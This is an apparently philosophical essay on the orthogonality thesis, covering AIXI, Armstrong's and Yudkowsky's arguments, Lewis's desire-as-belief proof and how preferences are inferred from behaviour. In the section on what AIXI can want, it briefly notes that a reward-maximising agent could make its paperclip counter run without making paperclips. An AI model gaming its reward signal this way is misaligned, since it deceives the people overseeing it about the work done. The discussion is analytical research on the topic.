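The best-known design of this kind comes from decision theory. The agent gives each available action a score, called its expected utility, and takes the action with the highest score:

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(r(a, w)), summed over every w

Jessica Taylor writes the formula roughly this way in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, although she thinks it is a poor basis for defending orthogonality. Here a is an action, w is one way the world might be, and P(w) is the agent's credence in w, its degree of belief expressed as a probability. The utility function U scores r(a, w), the outcome of taking action a in world w.

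Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory where one machine has a worn belt. The agent can keep the machine running tonight or stop it for repairs, and it thinks there is a 10% chance the belt is about to snap.

| | belt will last (P = 0.9) | belt is about to snap (P = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| keep running | 100 boxes, nobody hurt | 40 boxes, one person hurt |
| stop for repairs | 60 boxes, nobody hurt | 60 boxes, nobody hurt |

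If U counts boxes of paperclips, running the machine scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 and stopping it scores 60, so the agent keeps it running. If U instead ignores boxes and subtracts one for each person hurt, running scores −0.1 and stopping scores 0, so the agent stops the machine. The choice changes even though both calculations use the same probabilities and the same table of outcomes.

Suppose a mechanic then reports that the belt is in poor condition, and the agent raises its credence that the belt will snap to 0.7. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising credences, doesn't involve U, so the report should affect the credences of both versions of the agent equally. Running now scores only 58 boxes, so even the version that cares only about paperclips stops for repairs.

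When we imagined copying a physicist's knowledge and a collector's goal into one skull, nothing made the goal draw on the knowledge. The formula connects the two, and we can put any P with any U in it. (Other pairs of P and U would lead to the same choices, but that matters only when we try to infer P and U from behaviour.) Two agents that start with the same credences may still end up with different ones, because their goals lead them to look at different things.

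If credences are beliefs, agents of this design can combine any beliefs with any goals. McDowell could reply that a list of probabilities can't capture what a kind person sees in a friend's trouble. The formula also needs the agent's credences as inputs, and an intelligent agent must have some way to form them.

### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. He calls it AIXI. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. It chooses the action as follows:

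1. Consider every computer program that could be producing these inputs, and discard those that would have produced something different from what has arrived so far.
2. Give each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A 20-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one.
3. For every possible plan, work out the total future reward if q is the right program, multiply by the weight of q, and add up the results for all the programs.
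4. Take the first action of the plan with the highest total, then start again.

This is the expected-utility formula again, with the weights in place of P and total reward in place of U. AIXI gives simple explanations more weight but doesn't rule out complicated ones, and experience eliminates the wrong ones.

As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI explores when the information it might gain would bring more reward later, and stops when it is certain enough, so it doesn't need curiosity as an extra goal.

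Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Mathematicians can prove that no agent has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. AIXI doesn't do best in every environment, and no agent could. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 1 does in another. The agent can't find out which environment it is in before it acts.

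The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices of language make AIXI behave very badly. One choice makes AIXI stick to a fixed way of acting as long as the rewards it expects don't fall too close to zero. This weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent, but it gives no reason to think that AIXI would be worse at earning rewards for paperclips than for relieving suffering.

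No computer could run AIXI, however fast. Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which outperforms any agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps per cycle. For programs of 1,000 bits, roughly two lines of text, 2^l is about 10^301, which is far more steps than any computer possible in our universe could take.

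### What AIXI can want

AIXI maximises the reward it receives as input. Engineers could connect that input to a device that counts paperclips, but if AIXI found a way to make the counter run without any paperclips, it would have no reason to keep making them. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft of *General Purpose Intelligence* pointed out that AIXI maximises only a sensory signal, and Armstrong accepted the correction. Arbital also grants that it would be hard to rework AIXI so that it aimed to create huge diamonds rather than receive the inputs that usually go with diamonds.

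In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow a wider range of goals by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists if this function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference to the utility.

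For some goals, no policy is best. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This is a mild exception, since an agent that presses at step 1,000 gets 0.999, and its choice is little evidence that it is stupid. A more serious limit is that utility depends only on the history of what the agent does and observes. Two worlds that produce the same history must have the same utility, even if one contains more paperclips.

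AIXI also can't represent itself as part of its world, because its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI itself is not. Arbital describes later designs that can reason about and rewrite themselves. As of early 2017, the best of these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. But all of them left the choice of utility function open. Arbital concludes that anyone who thinks every AI must come to value all sapient life has to claim that engineers could make these designs efficient for that goal but couldn't make them efficient for making paperclips.

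These constructions support claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, but only as a possibility in principle. They need enormous or unlimited computing power, and AIXI and its generalisation cover only goals stated in terms of the agent's own experience. The constructions also leave open whether the laws of nature allow an intelligent agent with each goal.

### Stuart Armstrong's argument

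Stuart Armstrong (not David Armstrong, who described possible worlds as rearrangements of properties) tries to answer that further question. He asks us to imagine a super-agent like AIXI that has a goal G, which can be any goal apart from the few kinds he excludes. The super-agent uses all its intelligence to design the machine that would pursue G most effectively in our universe. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the super-agent could never exist, because the machine could exist.

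He then lists what anyone who denies his thesis must accept for at least one goal G:

- (a) No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- (b) A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- (c) A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources.
- (d) A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not achieve it.
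- (e) No alien society could achieve it either.
- (f) No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue G.
- (g) No evolutionary pressures could produce one.

Armstrong admits that the later claims on the list follow from (a) and "merely serve to illustrate how strong the first claim actually is", so the seven claims are not separate problems. If someone thinks (a) has a 10% chance of being true, and (a) implies the rest, then all seven together also have a 10% chance. It would be a mistake to treat the claims as independent and multiply seven 10% chances together to get one in ten million.

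The list could still help if we had independent evidence against one of the later claims, because (a) can't be more probable than anything it implies. Armstrong thinks that (d) contradicts everything we know about human nature. People will do almost anything for enough money or with a gun to their heads, but they would then be pursuing G only as a means to getting the money or staying alive. Claim (a) doesn't cover such people, so their success wouldn't count against it.

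Armstrong proposes to close this gap by putting the gunman and the victim inside one machine. One part of the machine measures progress towards G and punishes the other, which is clever and wants to avoid punishment. For Armstrong, anything that reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points has those outcomes as a goal, so the whole machine has the goal G. This is less clear if a final goal has to be something the agent wants for its own sake, since the part that does the thinking still wants only to avoid punishment.

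The super-agent example doesn't settle the matter either. If (a) is true and no efficient machine with goal G is possible, even the super-agent would fail to find one, just as an infinitely clever geometer couldn't find a way to trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler.

Armstrong's argument from oracles is better. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If one were connected to an AI of only human ability whose goal is to make paperclips, that AI could ask what would happen if it took various actions, then choose the one that leads to the most paperclips. It could also ask which plan would lead to the most, which is also a factual question. Together the two systems would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Someone who denies this is possible has to explain why predicting the results of its actions,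 a skill every superintelligence needs, would be unavailable for some goals.

One commenter on the draft suggested that going beyond a certain level of intelligence may take "philosophical ability", a knack for solving confusing problems that are hard to formalise, and that this ability may lead every agent that has it to adopt one particular goal. Many of the things that Armstrong says a denier must accept would then be true for a single reason. Armstrong replied that he meant to show only that this was very unlikely. Later in the exchange, someone asked why philosophical ability should lead to shared goals any more than mathematical ability does.

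Armstrong says his arguments don't prove his thesis for agents that people could build, but he defends the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on those agents' goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that his paper is unclear about whether it claims only theoretical possibility or something stronger. Neither the super-agent nor the oracle shows which goals are likely.

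### Getting paid for paperclips

Yudkowsky defends something stronger than possibility, namely claim 6, that pairing intelligence with a given goal costs nothing extra. He starts from the aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip. To earn it, we would need to answer two questions:

- How many paperclips would there be if we followed this plan?
- Which plan gets a high answer to that question?

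Neither question is about money. Payment gives us a reason to ask them but doesn't help us answer them. So if we could find a good plan when paid to, an agent that simply acts on the answers could find one at least as good without being paid. This also holds for hopeless goals, such as Arbital's example of making a certain digital fingerprint of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. We couldn't work out how to do that for any fee, so an agent that wanted it for its own sake would do no worse than we would.

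An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would still do other things that helped it make them. People who earned a galaxy for each paperclip they made would still harvest and eat food, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. The agent would also study electromagnetism, even if it had no curiosity, because a good planner would realize that studying physics would help it make more paperclips.

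But this assumes that the agent is already a good planner. We would do the aliens' job using what we learned as children, when we were curious about many things. Perhaps an agent that had wanted only paperclips from the beginning would never have learned as much. That would affect how agents become good planners, but two fully developed agents with different goals could still be equally good at the job.

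The argument could also fail because wanting something for its own sake involves a task that working for money doesn't. The agent may have to make sure that it keeps wanting paperclips as it improves itself, or that any successor it builds wants them too. Arbital accepts that this would count against strong orthogonality if it were especially hard for some goals. Defenders can't dismiss it as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

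### Agents with limited computers

Taylor objects that no real agent could apply the expected-utility formula in a complicated world. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 plans of twenty steps, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than three thousand years to check them all. Real agents must take shortcuts, and an agent made of shortcuts may not divide neatly into credences and a utility function. Taylor calls arguing from the formula "simply dodging the question", because it assumes an extremely intelligent agent from the start.

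Taylor is right that we can't infer from the formula what agents with limited computing power are like. But the weak thesis requires only one suitable agent for each goal, and that agent can have any internal structure. Taylor argues mainly against the strong thesis, and in the discussion of her essay she says that something like a paperclip-maximiser seems possible.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, explains why engineers often avoid a neat division between beliefs and goals. A visitor with a map can find her way to any address, but has to plan each journey. Someone who has driven to the same office for ten years gets there without thinking, but her habits are useless if the firm moves. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls the visitor's method direct and gives AIXI as the standard example. The commuter's method is amortised, meaning that it takes a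 lot of effort to learn but little each time it is used.

Many AI systems are like the commuter. According to Millidge, a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another. Some systems learn only the facts about the world that affect their own reward, so they lack the knowledge they need if the reward changes. To be ready for any goal, a system would have to store a great deal of information that is useless for its current goal and give up shortcuts that work only for that goal.

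This is a good argument against expecting such systems to accept any goal at any time. Millidge calls that property orthogonality at runtime, and distinguishes it from orthogonality in design. They differ in the order of the quantifiers:

In design: ∀G ◇ ∃x (x is highly intelligent, and x has the final goal G)

At runtime: ◇ ∃x ∀G (x is highly intelligent, and x could switch to the final goal G)

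There could be an agent for every goal without there being one agent that can accept any goal, just as a locksmith can make a key for every lock without making one key that opens them all. Only the agent that has to accept any goal loses efficiency by being general. An agent that will only ever want paperclips can save resources by learning nothing about opera, unless opera turns out to help with paperclips. Still, Millidge's point does limit what we can conclude from the worn belt example. We can't take a trained system that relieves suffering, change one component, and expect it to be as good at making paperclips. Someone would have to train another system, and that might be harder for some goals than for others.

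### Christiano's doubt

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in an exchange with Yudkowsky below Arbital's article. Yudkowsky's proposed test was whether a paperclip-maximiser could exist that was 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and had about equally good technology. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, which requires the shortfall to shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought a 99% chance of orthogonality was far too confident even if an agent needed to be only 50% efficient, though he would call orthogonality "very likely" by that looser standard.

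He suggested several ways in which having a particular goal might use up some of an agent's resources. A powerful agent may contain internal processes that spread because they are good at spreading, rather than because they serve the agent's goal. Keeping them in check takes constant effort, and an agent that wanted only to expand its own influence might need less of it. The most useful algorithms might also naturally optimise something the agent can sense, so that redirecting them towards the outside world always uses up some fixed share of its resources. Complicated goals might take more resources than simple ones if an agent's goal has to shape its behaviour in detail. An agent could have the simple goal of following the instructions in a certain envelope, but even that might take more space to represent than the simplest goals.

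Christiano thought that human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goals that agents pursued less efficiently. He thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal, which doesn't address efficiency. If any of his suggestions is right, claim 6 is false. Claim 4 could still be true, because an agent that wastes a twentieth of its effort can still be extremely intelligent.

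He didn't think a small loss would matter much in practice. In his simple model, two projects compete and the more productive one wins. If luck commonly doubles or halves a project's productivity, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. The handicap would matter more with more competitors, or in a contest long enough for the luck to even out.

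## Lewis's proof against equating desire with belief

We can put any credences and any utility function into the expected-utility formula, but someone who doubts that beliefs and goals are independent can add a rule about which pairs are rational. David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996) that one obvious rule of this kind conflicts with decision theory.

The rule is that a rational agent wants a thing exactly as strongly as she believes it would be good. If she is 90% sure that it would be good to help an old man across the street, then on a scale from 0 to 1 she wants to help him to degree 0.9. Lewis called this the desire-as-belief thesis:

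V(A) = C(g)

Here V(A) is how desirable the agent finds A, C gives her credences, and g is the proposition that A would be good. Each A has its own g, and the thesis leaves open what goodness consists in.

If the thesis is true, a rational agent can't change her mind about whether A would be good without changing how much she wants A. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) read the thesis as a claim about rational agents only, since ordinary people often want things they think are bad. They add that a Humean such as Smith could accept it. The thesis would still limit how beliefs and goals can combine in a rational agent. For example, an agent that was sure only kindness was good but wanted only paperclips would be irrational.

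### From the thesis to a contradiction

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which V(A) is an average over the different ways A could come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(A ∧ E) × C(E | A), summed over a list of alternatives E, exactly one of which is true

The bar in C(E | A) means "given". If a trip to the beach is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and your credence in sunshine given that you go is 0.7, the trip is worth 0.7.

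Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, sets out the simpler of Lewis's two proofs, which comes from the 1996 paper. In outline:

1. Suppose that V(A) = C(g) for every rational agent, whatever she has learned.
2. Learning A does not change V(A), because the weights in the average are already credences given A.
3. Learning A changes her credence in g from C(g) to C(g | A).
4. The thesis still holds after she learns A, so C(g | A) = C(g).
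5. But some news makes these two credences unequal, which contradicts step 4.

Suppose that C(A) = 0.5, C(g) = 0.4 and C(A and g) = 0.2. Then C(g | A) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the same as C(g). A reliable friend now tells the agent that A is true or A would be good, or both. She rules out the possibility that neither is the case, and divides her other credences by 0.7 so that they add up to 1 again:

| | before | after learning "A or g" |
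|---|---|---|
| A and g | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| A but not g | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| g but not A | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| neither | 0.3 | 0 |

Her credence in g is now 4/7, or about 0.57, but her credence in g given A is still (2/7) ÷ (5/7) = 0.4. According to the thesis, she should want A to degree 0.57 now and to degree 0.4 once she learns that it is true. But by step 2, learning that A is true can't change how much she wants it.

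Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, get the same result with different news, that A and g are not both true. With the same starting numbers, C(g | A) falls to 0 while C(g) falls only to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that news can make the two sides of the equation differ greatly, in either direction, so it doesn't help to say that desire matches belief only roughly.

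### Evidence for its own goodness

Step 4 is implausible even without the arithmetic, because it implies that nothing is ever evidence for its own goodness. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller imagines that John goes to a party only if he is in a good mood, and that the party will be a success if he is. John's arrival is then evidence that his coming is good.

In Lewis's own example, from the 1988 paper, Stanley has often escaped the anger of pirates by claiming to be an orphan. Frederic learns that this is false. He now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley, since they will soon find out too. He also thinks Stanley deserves their anger, so he wants it more than he did before.

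If the desire-as-belief thesis were true, no news could have both effects. Let A be the pirates' anger and E the news that Stanley is no orphan. The equality in step 4 would have to hold now, after learning E, and after learning that E is false. Together these three equalities imply:

(C(g | E) − C(g | ¬E)) × (C(E | A) − C(E)) = 0

So at least one of the two differences must be zero. If the first is zero, the news doesn't affect how good Frederic thinks the anger would be. If the second is zero, the news doesn't affect how likely he thinks the anger is.

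Williams doubts that every such update leaves the agent coherent. Perhaps nobody can learn a fact and nothing else, and change her views about the good only as the standard rule requires. The pirate example doesn't require the agent to learn something as odd as "A or g", though it still relies on that rule.

The arithmetic doesn't depend on what g means. If g is the proposition that A would satisfy the agent's own desires, or that A would lead to more paperclips, the same steps show that V(A) can't always equal C(g). Piller concludes that the proof must contain a mistake, since even a Humean expects a reflective agent to want what she believes best by her own standards. But perhaps the equation has the wrong form, since V(A) is an average *given A*, while C(g) isn't conditional on A.

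### Goodness given A

Huw Price made this point in a 1989 reply, using an example that Piller quotes. Price imagines that money is his sole joy and that he is his Aunt Agatha's only heir. In his view, her death this year would be good only if he then inherited a fortune, and he would inherit one unless there was a recession. But she would hate to die in a recession and would try to stay alive.

To put illustrative figures on this, suppose a recession is 50% likely, and Agatha's chance of dying is 25% if there is one and 75% if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good is 0.5. But if she does die, there is probably no recession, so his credence that her death is good *given* that she dies is 0.375/0.5 = 0.75. Jeffrey's average also comes to 0.75. Price therefore proposes:

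V(A) = C(g | A)

Learning A can't change a credence that is already given A, so Lewis's proof doesn't work against this version.

Piller objects that some people think this is the best possible world, containing everything good and nothing else. By Price's rule, they would fully want A and also fully want not-A. Piller finds this inconsistent, but it seems all right to me. They need only think that whichever happens will turn out to have been good, not that both are good, so they could reasonably welcome either.

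In earlier work on conditionals, Lewis had argued that, except in trivial cases, no fixed proposition has a credence that always equals the credence of g given A. So Price has to give up the claim that wanting A to some degree is believing some proposition to that degree.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, thinks nobody needed to say that. In his view a rational person wants a thing as much as the goodness she expects from it:

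V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ | A), summed over every degree of goodness i

Here Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Bradley and Stefánsson show why degrees of goodness are needed. Suppose you are out sailing and your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so Lewis's version of the thesis implies that your desire to save her has a strength close to 1. But your desire to save both is about twice as strong, and credences cannot exceed 1.

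Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept his equation. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. But if both can accept it, we can no longer use the equation to state what anti-Humeans believe and Humeans don't.

*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) defends the original equation. Campbell argues that if the equation is true, C(g) is already a conditional credence, the credence that something good happens given A. No new evidence could then make C(g) differ from C(g | A), and Lewis begged the question by treating A and g as logically independent. But Lewis's work on conditionals seems to imply that no proposition g could meet this condition. Campbell replies that this earlier work is controversial, and that an argument relying on it would differ from the one Lewis gave.

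### Does learning A leave V(A) unchanged?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2, as Stefánsson (2014) did in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*. On the standard reading of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be, and news of something you are already sure of is worth nothing. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is not very exciting. So V(A) moves towards zero as you become sure of A.

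How much this damages the proof depends on where we set the zero point for value. As you walk up a hill, the summit gets closer to your height, but its height above the sea stays the same. If we keep the value of each complete possible world fixed, as Williams does, step 2 follows from the formula. If we measure value from where the agent stands, the original thesis has the strange result that someone who learns that her friend has survived must become less sure that his survival is good. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this by letting the content of claims about goodness change as the agent learns, while her ranking of possible worlds can stay the same.

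Lewis defended step 2 by arguing that a full description of a possible world includes what is good there, so we don't need to consult our own opinions to value it. He wrote that if pain were the only good thing and we were all about to be in agony forever, that would be good, although he didn't believe that pain is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting claims about whether it would be good for that to be good.

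Bradley and List keep step 2 and the thesis, but restrict both. They treat the facts and the truth about what is good as separate variables, and multiply the probabilities of the two. Learning a fact then never changes the agent's views about what is good. They have to deny that any fact is evidence for its own goodness, which looks wrong for John and the party. But they think the thesis is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts, which would already include John's mood and how the party went. For anything less complete, such as John's arrival, how strongly an agent desires it may differ from how strongly they believe it is good.

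Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result and then suggest a way out through causal decision theory, which weights each outcome by how likely it *would be* if the agent did A, rather than by her credence in it given A. The two weightings differ in Newcomb's problem. There, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Taking both boxes is evidence that the closed box is empty, but it doesn't cause the box to be empty.

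Before you choose, you may think that the million is probably in the closed box and that taking both boxes would get you all the money. Once you learn that you took both, you expect it to be empty. So learning A can change the causal value of A, and step 2 fails.

The drawback is that we must measure desires as well as choices by causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted only for choices. Williams gives a reason for treating the two differently. If you woke up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and had forgotten what you chose, you might well hope that you had taken one box. He also reconstructs the proof for two common forms of causal decision theory. The proof fails for a form that relies on conditionals about what would happen, but he thinks it would be terrible to follow that form. On some theories of these conditionals, it is simply true that a fair coin tossed a billion times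 wouldn't land heads every time. Anyone following that form would then, for one extra sweet, play a game that sends them to hell if the coin does land heads every time.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that anti-Humeans could deny that decision theory can express their view, as McDowell presumably would.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit suggest that "A is good" may work like "I am hungry", which expresses different propositions when different people say it. What "A is good" expresses would depend partly on the speaker's state of mind. In the original thesis, each A has a single g such that V(A) = C(g) for every rational agent at every time. Their version requires only that, for every rational agent at every time, each A has some g that satisfies the equation. Since g can then change whenever the agent's credences do, Lewis's proof does not refute this version.

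Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it "too easy". Some proposition will usually have the right credence, but that is no reason to call it the proposition that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established theories of ethics supply a reason. According to subjectivism, for instance, to call something good is to report that you approve of it. A familiar objection is that, on this view, Ann and Bob don't contradict each other when she calls a plan good and he denies it. Hájek and Pettit reply that if Ann and Bob assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong, so they still have something to discuss.

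An anti-Humean who avoids Lewis's proof this way can hardly object to the paperclip agent. If "good" means roughly "approved of by me", the agent can correctly believe that making paperclips is good, and its desires will match its beliefs.

### Beliefs might still determine goals

Lewis set out to refute only one kind of opponent. Another holds that all rational agents must want the same thing. Let G be a single proposition, the same for everyone, that something objectively good happens. According to the view Lewis called Desire by Necessity, every rational agent satisfies:

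V(A) = C(G | A)

Lewis thought Price's proposal was really this view. Campbell notes that Lewis did not try to refute it and called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". His objection was that it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism. On Campbell's reading, Lewis was more concerned with the view that beliefs determine desires but that equally well-informed rational agents can still want different things.

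Desire by Necessity matters more to the question of whether beliefs and goals combine freely. If G is the proposition that nobody suffers, it implies that two rational agents with the same credences must want everything to the same degree, and that neither can want only paperclips. Yet all the principles in Lewis's proof hold. V(A) is still a weighted average, because C(G | A) = Σ C(G | A ∧ E) × C(E | A). Learning A leaves C(G | A) unchanged, and the equation V(A) = C(G | A) still holds after any update, because it applies to any credences. So even if Lewis's proof is sound, a complete set of beliefs might still determine a rational agent's goals. The mathematics works just as well if G is the proposition that there are a trillion paperclips, so it gives no reason to expect the shared goal to be kind.

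In *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, Nissan-Rozen proves that this view and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. If we accept those conditions, we have to give up Desire by Necessity as well, but beliefs could still determine goals in some way that neither equation describes.

Claim 4, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, could be true even if reason required V(A) = C(g). A brilliant planner could meet the requirement by believing that only paperclips are good, unless anyone that intelligent would be bound to correct that belief. It could also violate the requirement by believing that kindness is good while caring only about paperclips. That might make it irrational, but not unintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

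## How the same behaviour fits different beliefs and goals

If we know an agent's credences and utility function, we can work out what it will choose. But we usually have to infer what people and machines believe and want from what they do, which is harder because quite different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to exactly the same choices.

### Two reasons to take an umbrella

Iris thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely today. Omar thinks the probability of rain is 2/3, but he cares only half as much as Iris about anything that happens in the rain. Their utilities are:

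| | in rain | in dry weather | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, with umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Iris, without | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Omar, with umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Omar, without | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

Both take the umbrella. Omar's score for each option is two-thirds of Iris's, and this would still be true if we added a raincoat or a taxi, so they will always rank the options in the same order.

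Taylor gives a general recipe for such pairs in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. Pick some possible worlds, such as the rainy ones, and a positive number c. Multiply the probability of each of those worlds by c, and divide the utility of everything that happens in them by c. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, so divide all of them, including those of the other worlds, by their new total, Z. For the worlds you picked, this gives:

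P′(w) = c × P(w) / Z and U′ = U / c

When we multiply probability by utility, c cancels out. Every action's expected utility is therefore divided by Z, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In Omar's case, c is 2 and Z is 1.5.

New evidence doesn't make the two agents behave differently either. Suppose both hear a forecast that is three times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. By Bayes' theorem, Iris raises her credence in rain to 3/4 and Omar raises his to 6/7. Taking the umbrella now scores 7 for Iris and leaving it scores 2.5, while Omar's scores are 4 and about 1.43. Each of his scores is four-sevenths of hers, so they still make the same choice.

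We can replace any probabilities with any others by multiplying the utilities in each state of the world by a different factor, as long as neither set of probabilities includes a zero. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that the choices of someone who maximises expected utility leave these probabilities completely open. Even a full record of Iris's choices would be consistent with her thinking that rain is 1% likely or that it is 99% likely.

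### What Savage had to assume

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility. Exactly one set of probabilities fits the choices if we assume that an outcome has the same utility whichever state of the world it occurs in. Without that assumption, the same choices also fit other probabilities combined with different utilities.

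In the table, each outcome can occur in only one kind of weather, so Omar might just have different tastes from Iris. The difference is clearer with an outcome that can occur in either, such as winning $10. If this is worth 2 to Iris whatever the weather, it must be worth 2 to Omar on a dry day and only 1 in the rain. Decision theorists call a utility function like Omar's state-dependent.

Savage's method infers probabilities from bets. If you are indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry, the method implies that you think rain and dry weather are equally likely. Omar is indifferent because he values the money twice as much in the outcome he thinks is half as likely (2/3 × 1 = 1/3 × 2). The method therefore wrongly assigns him Iris's credence of 1/2.

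Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines a similar case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. He will bet as if she had a 2/3 chance of surviving. If he would not care about money at all after her death, he will bet as if he were certain she would live. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

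Savage's axioms do exclude some kinds of state-dependence. Suppose Mr Smith's wife has an even chance of dying, and $x is worth x to him if she lives but √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious. He can bet on her death or on an event that has a one in ten chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, which gives an expected utility of 10 rather than 5. For a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death, which gives 1.5 rather than 0.9. The axioms forbid this reversal, but they would allow her death to halve the value of money to him. To exclude Omar, we need the further assumption that utility never depends on the state, and we couldn't tell from any choice Omar makes whether that assumption is true of him.

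Savage replied to Aumann by describing the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith either wins $50 and his wife has died, or wins $50 and she has survived. Once the outcome includes everything he cares about, its value no longer depends on anything else. But Savage's theory also requires him to have preferences among all the ways of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that results in "$50 and my wife has survived" even if the operation kills her. Nobody could offer him that act, so we could never observe him choosing it.

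In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to work out beliefs from behaviour. A newer version of the theory needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state, but even two is too many. If someone thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, each of these acts would need to have the same outcome whether humanity ended or survived for another 200,000 years.

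If we keep the simpler descriptions and insist that utility doesn't depend on the state, we exclude ordinary preferences. Many people would value money differently if they were ill, and this isn't irrational. Economists who study insurance routinely allow for it.

### Evidence other than bets

One remedy is to ask Mr Smith about hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 30% chance of "$50 and she survives" and a 70% chance of "$20 and she dies". Since the lotteries specify the probabilities, his own beliefs about the operation don't affect his answers. We can work out his utilities from these answers, and then his beliefs from his ordinary bets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) states conditions under which this works. But Mr Smith can't choose how likely his wife is to survive, so we have to rely on what he says he would prefer.

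An agent's choices can also tell us more about their beliefs if the agent can influence the state of the world. Suppose Iris and Omar could switch on a noisy machine that keeps the rain away, and that a dry day beside it is worth 5 to each of them. Taking an umbrella scores 6 for Iris and 4 for Omar, so she would take hers and he would switch on the machine. We could still explain Omar's choices with Iris's credences if using the machine made a dry day worth more to him, say 7.5 instead of 5. Baccelli proves that if we exclude utilities that depend on the action in this way, and the agent has enough ways of influencing events, there may be only one set of probabilities that fits. He also shows that such influence isn't always necessary if the agent follows certain rules other than maximising expected utility.

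### Wanting tea, or failing to avoid it

The agents so far have always chosen whatever scored highest. Real people forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so we also have to decide how well they plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong (who also wrote *General Purpose Intelligence*) and Mindermann show that this makes the problem much worse. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a complete rule for what to do. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

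Suppose we know exactly what Nora would do in every situation, and that she makes tea every morning. At least four accounts fit:

- She wants tea and plans sensibly.
- She wants to avoid tea, but always does what is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
- She wants, at each moment, only to do exactly what she then does, and never thinks ahead.

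Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can pair the function with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Watching Nora in more situations wouldn't help us identify her reward function, since we already know what she would do in every situation.

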